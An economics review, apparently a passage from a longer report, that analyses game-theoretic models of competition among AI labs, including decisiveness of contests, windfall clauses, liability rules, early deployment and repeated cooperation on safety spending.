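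The contest's large part in the hurdle is a result of the calibration, because Gan also fitted the contest's sensitivity to a research share of 50 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points at that speed, so the contest must account for the rest. The method breaks down if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the labs would then spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5 and 10 percent, although an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general forecast.

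A bigger problem for a study of market shares is that the model leaves out service revenue. Labs can use some of their compute to serve customers, but the income does not enter their payoffs. The four labs in the table therefore use all their chips for research and safety and serve no customers. A company that depends on subscriptions could not do that for 15 months. Revenue would restrain research by giving labs another valuable use for their chips, but it could also speed research up if customers left as soon as a rival had a better model. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

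The omission also explains why Gan has to fix safety research at 5 percent. If serving customers earns nothing, a lab free to choose would move all its customer compute into safety. The model is therefore useful for studying how rivalry affects speed, but not how it affects the safety budget.

### Restraint and open publication

One careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level under the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would bring.

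When one of n nearly tied labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With two labs, this is always true. With four, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times that value, and in Gan's baseline it is worth three times that value. Slight restraint by one lab is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are many labs.

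Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up every other lab, so a lab would bear the full danger it added and weigh that against its own gain from earlier arrival. Labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

This depends on labs publishing their findings immediately and in full. A delay gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, and labs would be tempted to keep their best findings private. Gan adds that published findings would reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Publication also makes misuse easier, because anyone with enough chips could build on the findings without the labs' precautions.

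### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more bluntly that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

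Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it puts no limit on speed and each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Turning the four layers into law would not change that. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would take back part of the benefit by going faster:

| Compute spent on safety | Compute racing labs spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability of catastrophe, common rule |
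|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Even so, a drop from 75 to 54 percent would be a large improvement, and the accord may also work in ways the model can't represent. For example, an auditor might find a dangerous flaw, and a board committee might then stop a release. Gan states that the model does not measure how well such oversight works. But companies don't have to publish the audit results, so buyers still can't tell which developer is safer, and the accord gives them little new reason to reward the safer one.

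The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. A common rule on research speed would raise greater concerns because competitors would have to limit their efforts together. Gan suggests antitrust authorities should distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but the model does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

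### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide the same industry resources among more firms. They find that this fragmentation shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita 2026), an earlier version of this work, describes a race in which firms finish at random dates. The danger depends on how the first firm to finish has balanced speed against safety, and that firm wins the prize if there is no catastrophe. An extra rival weakens each firm's incentive to hurry, because the firm has fewer resources and less influence on who wins. But a firm's carelessness matters only if it finishes first, which is unlikely in a crowded race, so the firm worries less about being careless. Overall,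 an extra rival makes the industry move faster and increases the danger.

The toy model can illustrate the critical market size, beyond which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms. Suppose only the winner deploys, the prize is 100, r = 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 50. The firms then choose:

| Firms | Safety level | Probability of catastrophe | Average result for each firm |
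|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | +25 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 31% | +7.7 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 35% | −4.3 |

The critical size here is four. In general, it is two plus the ratio of the prize to the loss, so racing becomes unprofitable with fewer firms when the catastrophe is worse. With five firms, each loses 4.3 on average, but none wants to quit, because the other four would carry on with a 33 percent risk of catastrophe and the firm that left would lose 16.7 on average.

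*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger argument about timing. It assumes that every player suffers the catastrophe, whoever deploys first. The loss therefore cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy before its rivals, and a bigger catastrophe does not deter it. In the toy example with three firms, however, raising the loss from 0 to 50 raises the safety level from 0.60 to 0.69. A firm can't escape the loss by letting an equally careless rival win, but it can reduce the risk from its own system. The cancellation argument is therefore most convincing when developers can choose when to deploy but can't make deployment safer.

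In a June 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita argues that this situation helps explain why AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A common constraint would relieve the pressure on each company to keep up. The article also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which is a more hopeful result about restraint than Gan's.

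### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Most of these models favor fewer developers, but they can give different answers about a particular merger or closure because they treat the remaining firms' resources differently. Suppose one of three labs closes and sells its chips to the other two. In Gan's model, the risk is the same as if the chips had been destroyed. Each remaining lab has one and a half times as much compute, so it can match the research pace it would have had without the extra chips by using about 7 percent of its compute for research instead of 11 percent. The rest goes to customers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources go to either speed or safety, and they make the firms safer only if the industry is below its critical size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors first and supporting the remaining ones afterward.

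The models also differ in which developers can cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed could make the race safer. Suppose such a project, with a 5 percent risk of disaster, joins three firms that each have a 40 percent risk. If only the first to finish can cause a disaster and the project wins a quarter of the time, the overall risk falls from 40 to 31 percent. If all four deploy and their failures are independent, the risk rises from 78 to 79 percent. In that case, the project would reduce the risk only if it made the private firms more careful or replaced one of them.

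Another source of disagreement is whether danger depends on the industry's total effort or on the effort of its most advanced developer. When three equal firms become two in the basic contest at r = 1, total spending falls from 66.7 to 50, but each remaining firm's spending rises from 22.2 to 25. Having fewer developers would then reduce total research but speed up progress at the frontier.

Consolidation also has to last. If entry costs 10, a third firm would soon replace the one that left, because it could expect to keep 11.1. To hold the number at two, a government would have to keep others out, for example by licensing frontier development. Each of the two firms would then keep 25, or 15 after entry costs, instead of the 1.1 left to each of three firms. They could afford far more safety work, but the contest wouldn't make them spend the money that way.

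## Market share combined with a decisive-advantage prize

A developer can earn a share of the market every year and still hope for a much larger prize, such as a lead that no rival can ever overcome. Only one developer can win this decisive-advantage prize, but even a small chance of winning it can undo much of the restraint that a shared market would otherwise bring.

Let M be the value of the market, which the developers share with decisiveness r₁. Let D be the expected value of the prize, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that it exists at all, and let r₂ be the decisiveness of the contest for it. A firm that spends xᵢ then expects

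πᵢ = M · xᵢ^r₁ / (x₁^r₁ + … + xₙ^r₁) + D · xᵢ^r₂ / (x₁^r₂ + … + xₙ^r₂) − xᵢ

The earlier spending formula applies to each part separately, so n identical firms each spend

x = (n − 1)(r₁M + r₂D) / n²

Three firms that share a market of 100 at r₁ = 1 spend 22.2 each. Adding an expected prize of 50 at r₂ = 2 raises this to 44.4 each. The prize is a third of the total expected value but causes half the spending, because each dollar of it induces twice as much spending as a dollar of the market. Each firm's expected profit falls from 11.1 to 5.6, even though there is 50 more to win.

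Even an unlikely prize can have this effect if it is large enough. In a market worth $30 billion a year, the same ratios apply if developers believe there is a 0.15 percent chance each year of winning a prize worth $10 trillion. If r₁ and r₂ refer to capability, giving up one percent of capability for safety costs each developer about $133 million a year with the prize, compared with $67 million without it.

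### When the prize matters less

In a year when nobody wins the prize, each firm in the example earns 33.3 from customers and spends 44.4, so it depends on investors who also believe in the prize to finance the difference. At r₂ = 2, three equal firms can all break even only if the prize, D, is no larger than M.

The prize also has little effect if one firm is clearly going to win it. *A nested contest* (Amegashie, 2012) studies a contest between two players with two possible judges. One judge gives the whole prize to the player who makes more effort, and the other holds a lottery at r = 1. For players who care only about average profit, this contest is equivalent to a shared market plus an extremely decisive prize.

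Suppose the total prize is 100 and the players are equal. If the lottery always decided, they would spend a total of 50. But if the strict judge decides even a quarter of the time, they spend a total of 100 on average, as much as if that judge always decided.

The result is very different when one player gets twice as much from each dollar. If the strict judge decides less than about 5 percent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both players behave as if the decisive part of the prize didn't exist. The stronger player already puts more effort into the lottery, so it wins the decisive part without extra effort, and the weaker player would have to spend too much to overtake it. With a fourfold advantage, the limit is 15 percent. A small decisive prize therefore changes behavior most when the leading developers are closely matched.

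Sports leagues have a similar mixture of payoffs. *Overinvestment in Team Sports Leagues* (Dietl, Franck and Lang, 2008) models clubs that divide league revenue while the champion also receives an outside prize, such as qualification for an international competition. The clubs overinvest more in players when the outside prize is larger, and less when they share more of the league's revenue.

A more evenly shared market could in principle offset a decisive prize. But in the example with three AI developers, spending would fall back to 22.2 only if the market were divided equally regardless of performance (r₁ = 0). The AI industry has no equivalent of a sports league's office that could impose such a rule on customers.

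### Payments along the way and a prize at the end

*To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of payoff in a race game. Fernández Domingos and Han used a version of this game in their experiment. In the original, two developers race until one completes W steps and wins a prize B. Each round, they divide a benefit b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c, and an unsafe one moves s times as fast. A winner that has always been unsafe loses everything with some probability, which is the risk in the table below.

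Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give the average payoffs per round and use b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000. With s = 1.5, and developers that are either always safe or always unsafe, their formulas imply:

| Steps to the prize | Both do better if both are safe | Unsafe pays against a safe rival | Unsafe pays against an unsafe rival |
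|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | risk above 34% | risk below 67% | risk below 99% |
| 2,500 | risk above 40% | risk below 64% | risk below 88% |
| 1 million | risk above 50% | risk below 58% | risk below 70% |

At a risk of 80 percent, two unsafe developers in the 100-step race earn an average of 15.4 per round, while two safe ones would earn 51. But a developer that switched to safety while its rival stayed unsafe would lose the prize and earn only 0.6. In the million-step race, the same risk would make safety the better choice whatever the rival did.

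The reason for unsafe play also changes with the length of the race. Against a safe rival, unsafe play in the 100-step race adds 101.4 to the payoff per round before accidents, and 100 of this comes from the prize. In the million-step race it adds 1.41, of which 1 is the saved cost of safety, 0.4 is extra market share and 0.01 comes from the prize. As the race lengthens, the prize becomes negligible, but developers may still be unsafe because precautions are expensive and slow them down.

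Customers have much more influence in the long race. In the game, customers may discover unsafe development and refuse to buy the product that round. If the chance of this is 50 percent, unsafe play in the million-step race is never the better choice against an unsafe rival, and is better against a safe one only if the risk is below 17 percent. In the 100-step race, the same chance lowers the risk limit only from 99 to 98 percent against an unsafe rival and from 67 to 66 percent against a safe one, because losing some customers matters little to a developer that expects to win an enormous prize soon.

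In the original model, developers gradually copy more successful ones instead of calculating their best choice. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe development becomes rarer when a few developers interact with many others and most interact with only a few. Arranging developers on a regular grid, where each has the same number of neighbors, makes little difference. The result for uneven networks may be encouraging for the wider AI industry, but the handful of companies at the frontier all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

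In this game, an accident harms only the unsafe winner, who loses its earnings. When others share the harm, the prize can cause a different problem.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is about the moment when two players could each deploy a powerful system. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability a, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a harm H, whoever deployed it. The second mover receives a fraction S of the value, so the expected payoffs are

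first mover: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)H − I

second mover: SaV − (1 − a)H

The expected harm cancels out, so deploying first is better than deploying second once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)a). But deploying first is profitable only if V exceeds (I + (1 − a)H) / ((1 − S)a). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because each player would rather deploy first even though it expects a loss.

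Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, the harm is 200 and the winner takes everything. If V is 50, the first mover expects to lose 10 and the second mover expects to lose 40, so both want to go first. The suicide region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If the harm doubles to 400, the region grows because the players still start racing at 12.5, but deployment isn't profitable until V reaches 112.5.

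Giving the second mover part of the value delays the race:

| Second mover's share | Players race to deploy when V exceeds | First mover profits when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 83.3 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 50% | never | 125 |

The suicide region disappears when the second mover's share reaches

S* = (1 − a)H / (I + 2(1 − a)H)

which is 44.4 percent here and approaches one half as the harm grows. At that share, the players also deploy only when their combined expected gain is positive. Smaller shares help much less. With an equal split, neither wants to go first at all, since the second mover gets the same value without paying for deployment. Tan regards this excess caution as a useful margin for error when the danger is uncertain.

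A market with low decisiveness could provide the required share without any agreement. If moving first were equivalent to a 10 percent lead in capability, the second mover would keep 44.4 percent of the market when r is about 2.3. But this closes the region only if the system's whole value comes from the market. If the system also brings a decisive advantage, the second mover's share of the total value may be tiny.

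The argument depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If a player at V = 50 knew that its rival would wait, it would wait too, because deploying would give it a loss of 10 and waiting would give it zero. Two players who trust each other to wait can therefore avoid the race.

Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race starts, while his describes players who already expect each other to accelerate. The size of the danger may therefore strongly affect whether a race starts but have very little effect on whether it stops.

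How much the loser loses also affects whether restraint can last. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that wins safely receives 1 and one that loses safely receives 1 minus the winner's advantage. The paper sets safety at 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 in a race. Suppose these are the chances of avoiding a disaster that leaves both players with nothing, and that a player who races alone is certain to win. Then neither of two equal players gains by breaking a moratorium if the winner's advantage is below 0.3.

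Each player may also believe that its own system is safer. If a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, a harm of 200 adds 20 to the value it places on going first. That is twice the cost of deployment in the example, so it would rather deploy first even if the system were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the harm, so the developers most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry if they distrust their rivals. Altman used similar logic in 2015 when he argued that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

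A limited disaster might not stop the race either. It could convince both players that H is larger than they thought, but H doesn't affect when they start racing, and the saviour premium would make each more eager to go first. Tan thinks such a warning would help mainly if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by requiring developers to deposit money they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In his model, a deposit of 2H removes the suicide region when the winner takes everything. That deposit would be 400 in the example and impossibly large for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still delay deployment.

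### Promising to share the prize

Developers could also agree in advance to give up part of the prize. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the clause, along with shared safety benchmarks and joint testing, as a way to keep AI development from becoming an arms race.

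Bova, Müller and Harack add such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Let t be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates, and let d measure how bad a donation is, on the same scale as enmity e. At d = 0.4, each developer values a donated prize at 60 percent of one it keeps. The clause lowers the enmity that matters for the race from e to

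e(1 − t) / (1 − td)

In the earlier example with e = 1, a team that led its closest rival by 0.2 could maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If d = 0.4 and the winner must donate 87 percent of the prize, the leader can choose full safety because the rival no longer gains enough from winning to justify the risk of overtaking the leader. Despite the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0 to 0.52.

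It is easier to persuade developers to sign the donation clause when the race is more dangerous. In one example, three teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. They don't yet know who is ahead, but they expect everyone to find out before choosing how much safety to give up. The formulas imply that all three would promise to donate the whole prize if they valued a donated prize at more than about 16 percent of one they kept. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should apply only if everyone signs, so that no developer can benefit from the others' promises without making one.

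Once the developers learn their positions, they usually still prefer the clause to no clause, but the leader would often like a weaker one. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from donating.

It is harder to believe that the winner will pay. The money is due after the race, when the winner gains no further safety by keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. If developers doubt that the winner will pay, the clause loses much of its effect before anyone has won. In the example with an 87 percent donation, the leader's safety level falls from 1 to 0.63 if all developers think there is a 90 percent chance that the winner will pay. If they think the chance is 50 percent, it falls to 0.29, not much better than the 0.2 without any clause.

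A windfall clause, which is a promise to donate very large commercial profits, could be credible because courts and tax authorities would still have power over the company. But if the prize is lasting dominance over rivals and perhaps governments, nobody can force the winner to pay. A safety deposit avoids this problem because the developer puts the money in escrow before deployment, but a developer can't put a prize in escrow before winning it. Windfall clauses are therefore more promising for reducing the commercial part of a winner-take-all payoff than for sharing a decisive advantage.

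### Whether a decisive prize exists

The main reason to expect a decisive prize is that AI can help improve AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a cycle in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next generation. They argue that the work of coding agents at AI companies may already show the early stages of this cycle. Better AI also attracts investment and pays for research on better chips. If progress feeds on itself strongly enough, a small lead could become a very large one before rivals could respond.

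Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leads in AI are hard to keep. They mainly dispute the idea of a race between the United States and China, but many of their examples involve companies. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google in generative AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

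Rivals can also train models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They add that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer when others use it. Even a developer with the best product may therefore be unable to keep its customers.

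They accept that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and employees who change jobs. They argue that self-improvement would give a lasting advantage only if it produced exponential growth, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent such growth. Rivals would also catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

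The examples of fast imitation are good evidence about released products but weaker evidence about a system that a developer keeps for its own research. Rivals can't distill a model they can't use, and they may not know that a new method works if nobody has announced it. Theft and departing employees would still spread some knowledge, but probably more slowly.

A four-month lead also represents more progress when research is faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a rival that remained four months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 40 months. Even a lead that large could be temporary. A temporary lead is worth a lot of money in a market, but it becomes a decisive advantage only if the leader can use it to stop rivals from catching up.

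Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about countries, arguing that lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralize China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. Companies would face further obstacles, since governments could seize their computers or force them to share their technology. Tan, by contrast, assumes that the first to develop artificial general intelligence would dominate economically and militarily, leaving the second with almost nothing. His model shows what would follow from this assumption but provides little evidence for it.

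The case for a large temporary lead is stronger than the case for permanent dominance, but developers can race for a prize that doesn't exist. *To Regulate or Not* points out that belief in a race for AI supremacy can make the race real, and Arbel and Tokson have the same worry about governments. In the two-part model, D depends on what developers and their investors believe. With a $30 billion market and a possible prize of $10 trillion at r₂ = 2, the prize would add at least a tenth to developers' spending unless they and their investors put its chance below about one in 7,000 a year.

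## Competition repeated over model generations

AI developers release new models every few months, restarting the contest each time. A developer's market share today may affect the strength of its next model, so a small lead can matter for years. Developers can also respond to what their rivals did last time, which may make restraint worthwhile even when it would make no sense in a single contest.

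### How a lead carries over

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead can last. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its next model. A lab with better internal models can do research faster. Customers whose AI agents have learned their habits find it hard to switch. A larger market share also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and researchers.

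Switching costs make a temporary lead more valuable in a new market but barely change its value in a mature one. Suppose a fifth of customers reconsider their supplier each year. In a mature market, a developer that leads for one year wins a fifth of the customers it would win if everyone reconsidered every year, but it also loses them more slowly, so its total gain is about the same. In a new market, everyone is choosing a first supplier, so the same lead takes full effect at once and is worth five times as much in the long run. Developers therefore have the most reason to rush while many customers have no supplier yet.

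Data, revenue and faster research can make a lead feed on itself. Imagine that half of any lead in capability survives into the next generation, because rivals copy the rest, and that earning one percent more than a rival makes the next model 0.1 percent better. A one percent lead brings in r percent more revenue than the rival earns, so it leaves a lead of 0.5 + 0.1r percent in the next generation. Suppose three equal developers share $30 billion a year, each year brings a new generation, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. If one of them gives up one percent of its capability in a single generation, it loses:

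| r (in capability) | Gap left in the next generation | Loss in the first year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | $67 million | $145 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $200 million | $714 million |
| 5 | 1.0% | $333 million | $3.3 billion |

Raising r from 1 to 5 makes the first-year loss five times as large and the total loss 23 times as large. Above r = 5, gaps grow from one generation to the next, and even a tiny lead eventually becomes dominance. These figures assume that research budgets follow revenue. A lagging firm whose investors still believe in it can spend more than it earns, which weakens the feedback from revenue to research.

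Repetition can also raise the cost of an accident. In the one-year contest, lowering the risk of a private accident by one percentage point was worth $100 million to a developer that stood to lose a year's revenue of $10 billion. If the accident would drive the developer out of the market for good, the same reduction is worth $1 billion. At r = 3, giving up one percent of its capability would cost the developer $200 million in the one-year contest, so it would not do so for this reduction. In the repeated contest it would if leads fade, because the cost is then $714 million. In this example, repetition makes a developer more careful if leads fade and less careful if they grow. If customers would forgive the accident within a year, however, repetition raises only the cost of falling behind.

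### Contests with an incumbent

Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025) studied a repeated raffle with carry-over in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*. Two players buy tickets for a prize of 1,000, and the winner of each raffle keeps three fifths of the tickets it bought for use in the next one. In the long-run equilibrium, the incumbent buys 174 new tickets and the challenger buys 277. Carried-over tickets bring the incumbent's total to about 279, so it spends less than the challenger but is hardly more likely to win, and it loses about half the time. Total spending is 452, compared with 500 when nothing carries over.

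Deck and colleagues then ran the contest with 80 volunteers, mostly business students. Without carry-over, pairs spent about 694 per raffle at first and 644 later. With carry-over, they spent 957 at first and 1,038 later, which was more than the prize was worth. They spent the most in the opening raffle, when neither player was the incumbent yet, and in the later rounds they spent almost 1,200 on that raffle. Carry-over discouraged challengers, but incumbents retaliated when challenged.

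Only the winner keeps anything in this raffle, whereas developers that share a market each keep some of their customers and data. In an earlier experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, which Deck and colleagues review, both players could carry over part of their spending. They spent more in early periods, but less in total than without carry-over. Carry-over is therefore more likely to increase total spending when it rewards only the leader.

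Whether laggards give up depends on how long past success counts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) compares two kinds of long contest. In a contest like a best-of-seven series, only the number of wins matters, so an early win keeps its value. The player who falls behind becomes discouraged, and total effort stays well below the value of the prize, however long the series. But if a player has to win several battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's progress, so the laggard keeps trying and total effort can come close to the full value of the prize.

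User data and revenue accumulate like wins in a series. A new training method that makes old data and code much less useful is more like a defeat that resets the count of wins. An industry where such methods appear often will see more leapfrogging, but its leaders will less often be secure enough that they could shift effort from competing to safety.

### Deploying too early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci ask when a lasting first-mover advantage makes companies deploy a system before they know it is safe. In their model, two firms can each deploy now or test for one period and then decide whether to deploy. For example, a firm that has the market to itself earns a profit of 100 per period if its system is safe and pays a liability of 250 if it is not. Payoffs are proportional to market share, so when both firms deploy, each earns half the profit or pays half the liability. Deployment reveals whether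 a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period.

If only one firm deploys early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market when its rival arrives, and the rival gets 1 − k.

Suppose each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the two risks are independent, and testing always detects an unsafe system. A firm that deploys early and alone expects to make 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 250 = −5 in the first period. It learns nothing that a test wouldn't have told it. Its only gain is the extra market share later, and this matters only if the rival's system is safe too. So it deploys early if

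δ · Pr(both safe) · (k − ½) · 100 > 5

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With δ = 1 and a 49 percent chance that both systems are safe, k has to exceed about 0.60. At k = 0.65, the expected profits over both periods are:

| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 45.5 each | A 38.2, B 47.9 |
| **A deploys early** | A 47.9, B 38.2 | 43.0 each |

Each firm does better by deploying early, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited. Neither gains market share, since they split the market equally either way.

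A first-mover advantage of 60 to 40 equals a capability lead of 50 percent at r = 1, but only about 8 percent at r = 5. A short head start can therefore be enough in a steep market. The required advantage also shrinks if the second period stands for many later generations. At δ = 10, waiting fails once the first mover can keep 51 percent.

Between k = 0.55 and k = 0.60, a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait and deploys early if it expects its rival to deploy early. The rival's entry halves the firm's expected first-period loss, from 5 to 2.5, because the two split the market and the liability. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. The firms could avoid it without any agreement or penalty if each trusted the other to wait.

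The number of firms that would deploy early depends on the assumption that they split the liability. If each unsafe system instead cost its developer the full 250, however few customers it had, a firm that deployed early alongside a rival would expect to lose 40 in the first period. No first-mover advantage would make up for that loss, so at most one firm would deploy early.

Correlated risks make the race more likely. If the two systems are always both safe or both unsafe, perhaps because they rely on the same methods, the chance that both are safe rises from 49 to 70 percent. A firm whose system is safe is then certain to face a rival, so a head start is worth more. Early deployment becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, at k = 0.57 instead of 0.60, and the fear of missing out begins at k = 0.54 instead of 0.55.

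A fairly small increase in liability can stop the race in this example. At k = 0.65, raising liability from 250 to about 282 makes waiting the best choice even against a rival that deploys early. At k = 0.75, it would have to rise to 315. For a monopolist, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is the harm to society divided by one plus the ratio of customers' benefits to the firm's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay a third of the harm. Competing firms can still deploy too early at that level because they are also competing for market share.

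### Deploying too late

Competition can cause the opposite problem when tests are unreliable and a firm can learn from its rival's experience. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and the liability is only 100. Testing detects an unsafe system 70 percent of the time, and k = 0.6. If both firms deploy early, each expects to make 10. If only one does, it expects to make 4 and the other 16, because the other can watch what happens and enter only if the system is safe. If both rely on testing, each expects to make 4.7.

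Neither firm wants to deploy first or to join a rival that has, so both wait and make less than half of what they would have made by deploying together. This is too little entry for the firms, but it may not be for the public, because the firms' experiment puts other people at risk. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society as a whole is best off when neither firm deploys early, so the firms' free-riding would protect the public.

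These results apply to systems that a firm can withdraw after something goes wrong. They also leave out spending on safety, so a firm's only choice is when to deploy.

### Punishing a rival that cuts safety

Rivals that meet repeatedly can each take precautions as long as the other does, and stop if the other cheats. A firm will cooperate if it would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating now.

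In the toy model, a firm's chance of avoiding a private accident equals the fraction of its resources it puts into safety, and an accident costs the firm its revenue for one generation. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 per generation and agree to put 80 percent of their resources into safety. If one cheats, both permanently return to the safety levels they would choose in a single contest.

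| r | Each earns while both cooperate | A cheater earns at first | Each earns afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 40 | 62.1 | 14.3 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 40 | 74.2 | 4.5 | 0.49 |

Here δ is the value of the next generation's profit relative to this one's, adjusted for the chance that there will be a next generation. Higher decisiveness makes cheating much more tempting, but it also increases the loss when cooperation breaks down. Cooperation is therefore barely harder to sustain at r = 20 than at r = 5.

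The number of developers makes a larger difference. At r = 5, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.46 with two firms to 0.62 with three and 0.76 with five, because a cheater can take customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of the market.

Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If a firm can cheat for T generations before the other responds, cooperation requires

δᵀ ≥ (cheating profit − cooperative profit) / (cheating profit − profit afterwards)

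For two firms at r = 5, δ must then be at least 0.68 if detection takes two generations and 0.82 if it takes four. Carry-over makes cooperation harder to sustain, because the cheater enters the punishment phase with a lead. In practice, rivals can see a new model's capabilities much more easily than the precautions behind it. A developer that has found a better method may look like one that skipped its safety work, and retaliating against it would end cooperation by mistake.

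Retaliation is also dangerous for everyone else, since in this model it means cutting safety. The public benefits from the threat of retaliation only if nobody has to carry it out.

### Short horizons and the last generation

If developers think the current contest may soon end, they have less reason to keep cooperating. Suppose they value the next generation's money at 95 percent of this generation's but see only a 50 percent chance that the contest will continue. Their δ is then 0.475, which is barely enough to sustain cooperation between two firms at r = 5 and too little at r = 20.

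If both firms know which generation will be the last, cooperation on safety fails from the start. Neither firm can punish cheating in the last generation, so both cut safety then. Since they will do this whatever happens in the generation before, they have no reason to cooperate in that one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation. A prize at the end of the race would add to the temptation in the last generation, but the argument doesn't require one.

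Cooperation can survive a known ending if restraint is an equilibrium of the last contest. The early-deployment game meets this condition when k lies between 0.55 and 0.60. Each firm is then willing to wait in the last generation if it expects the other to wait, so backward induction does not rule out waiting in earlier generations.

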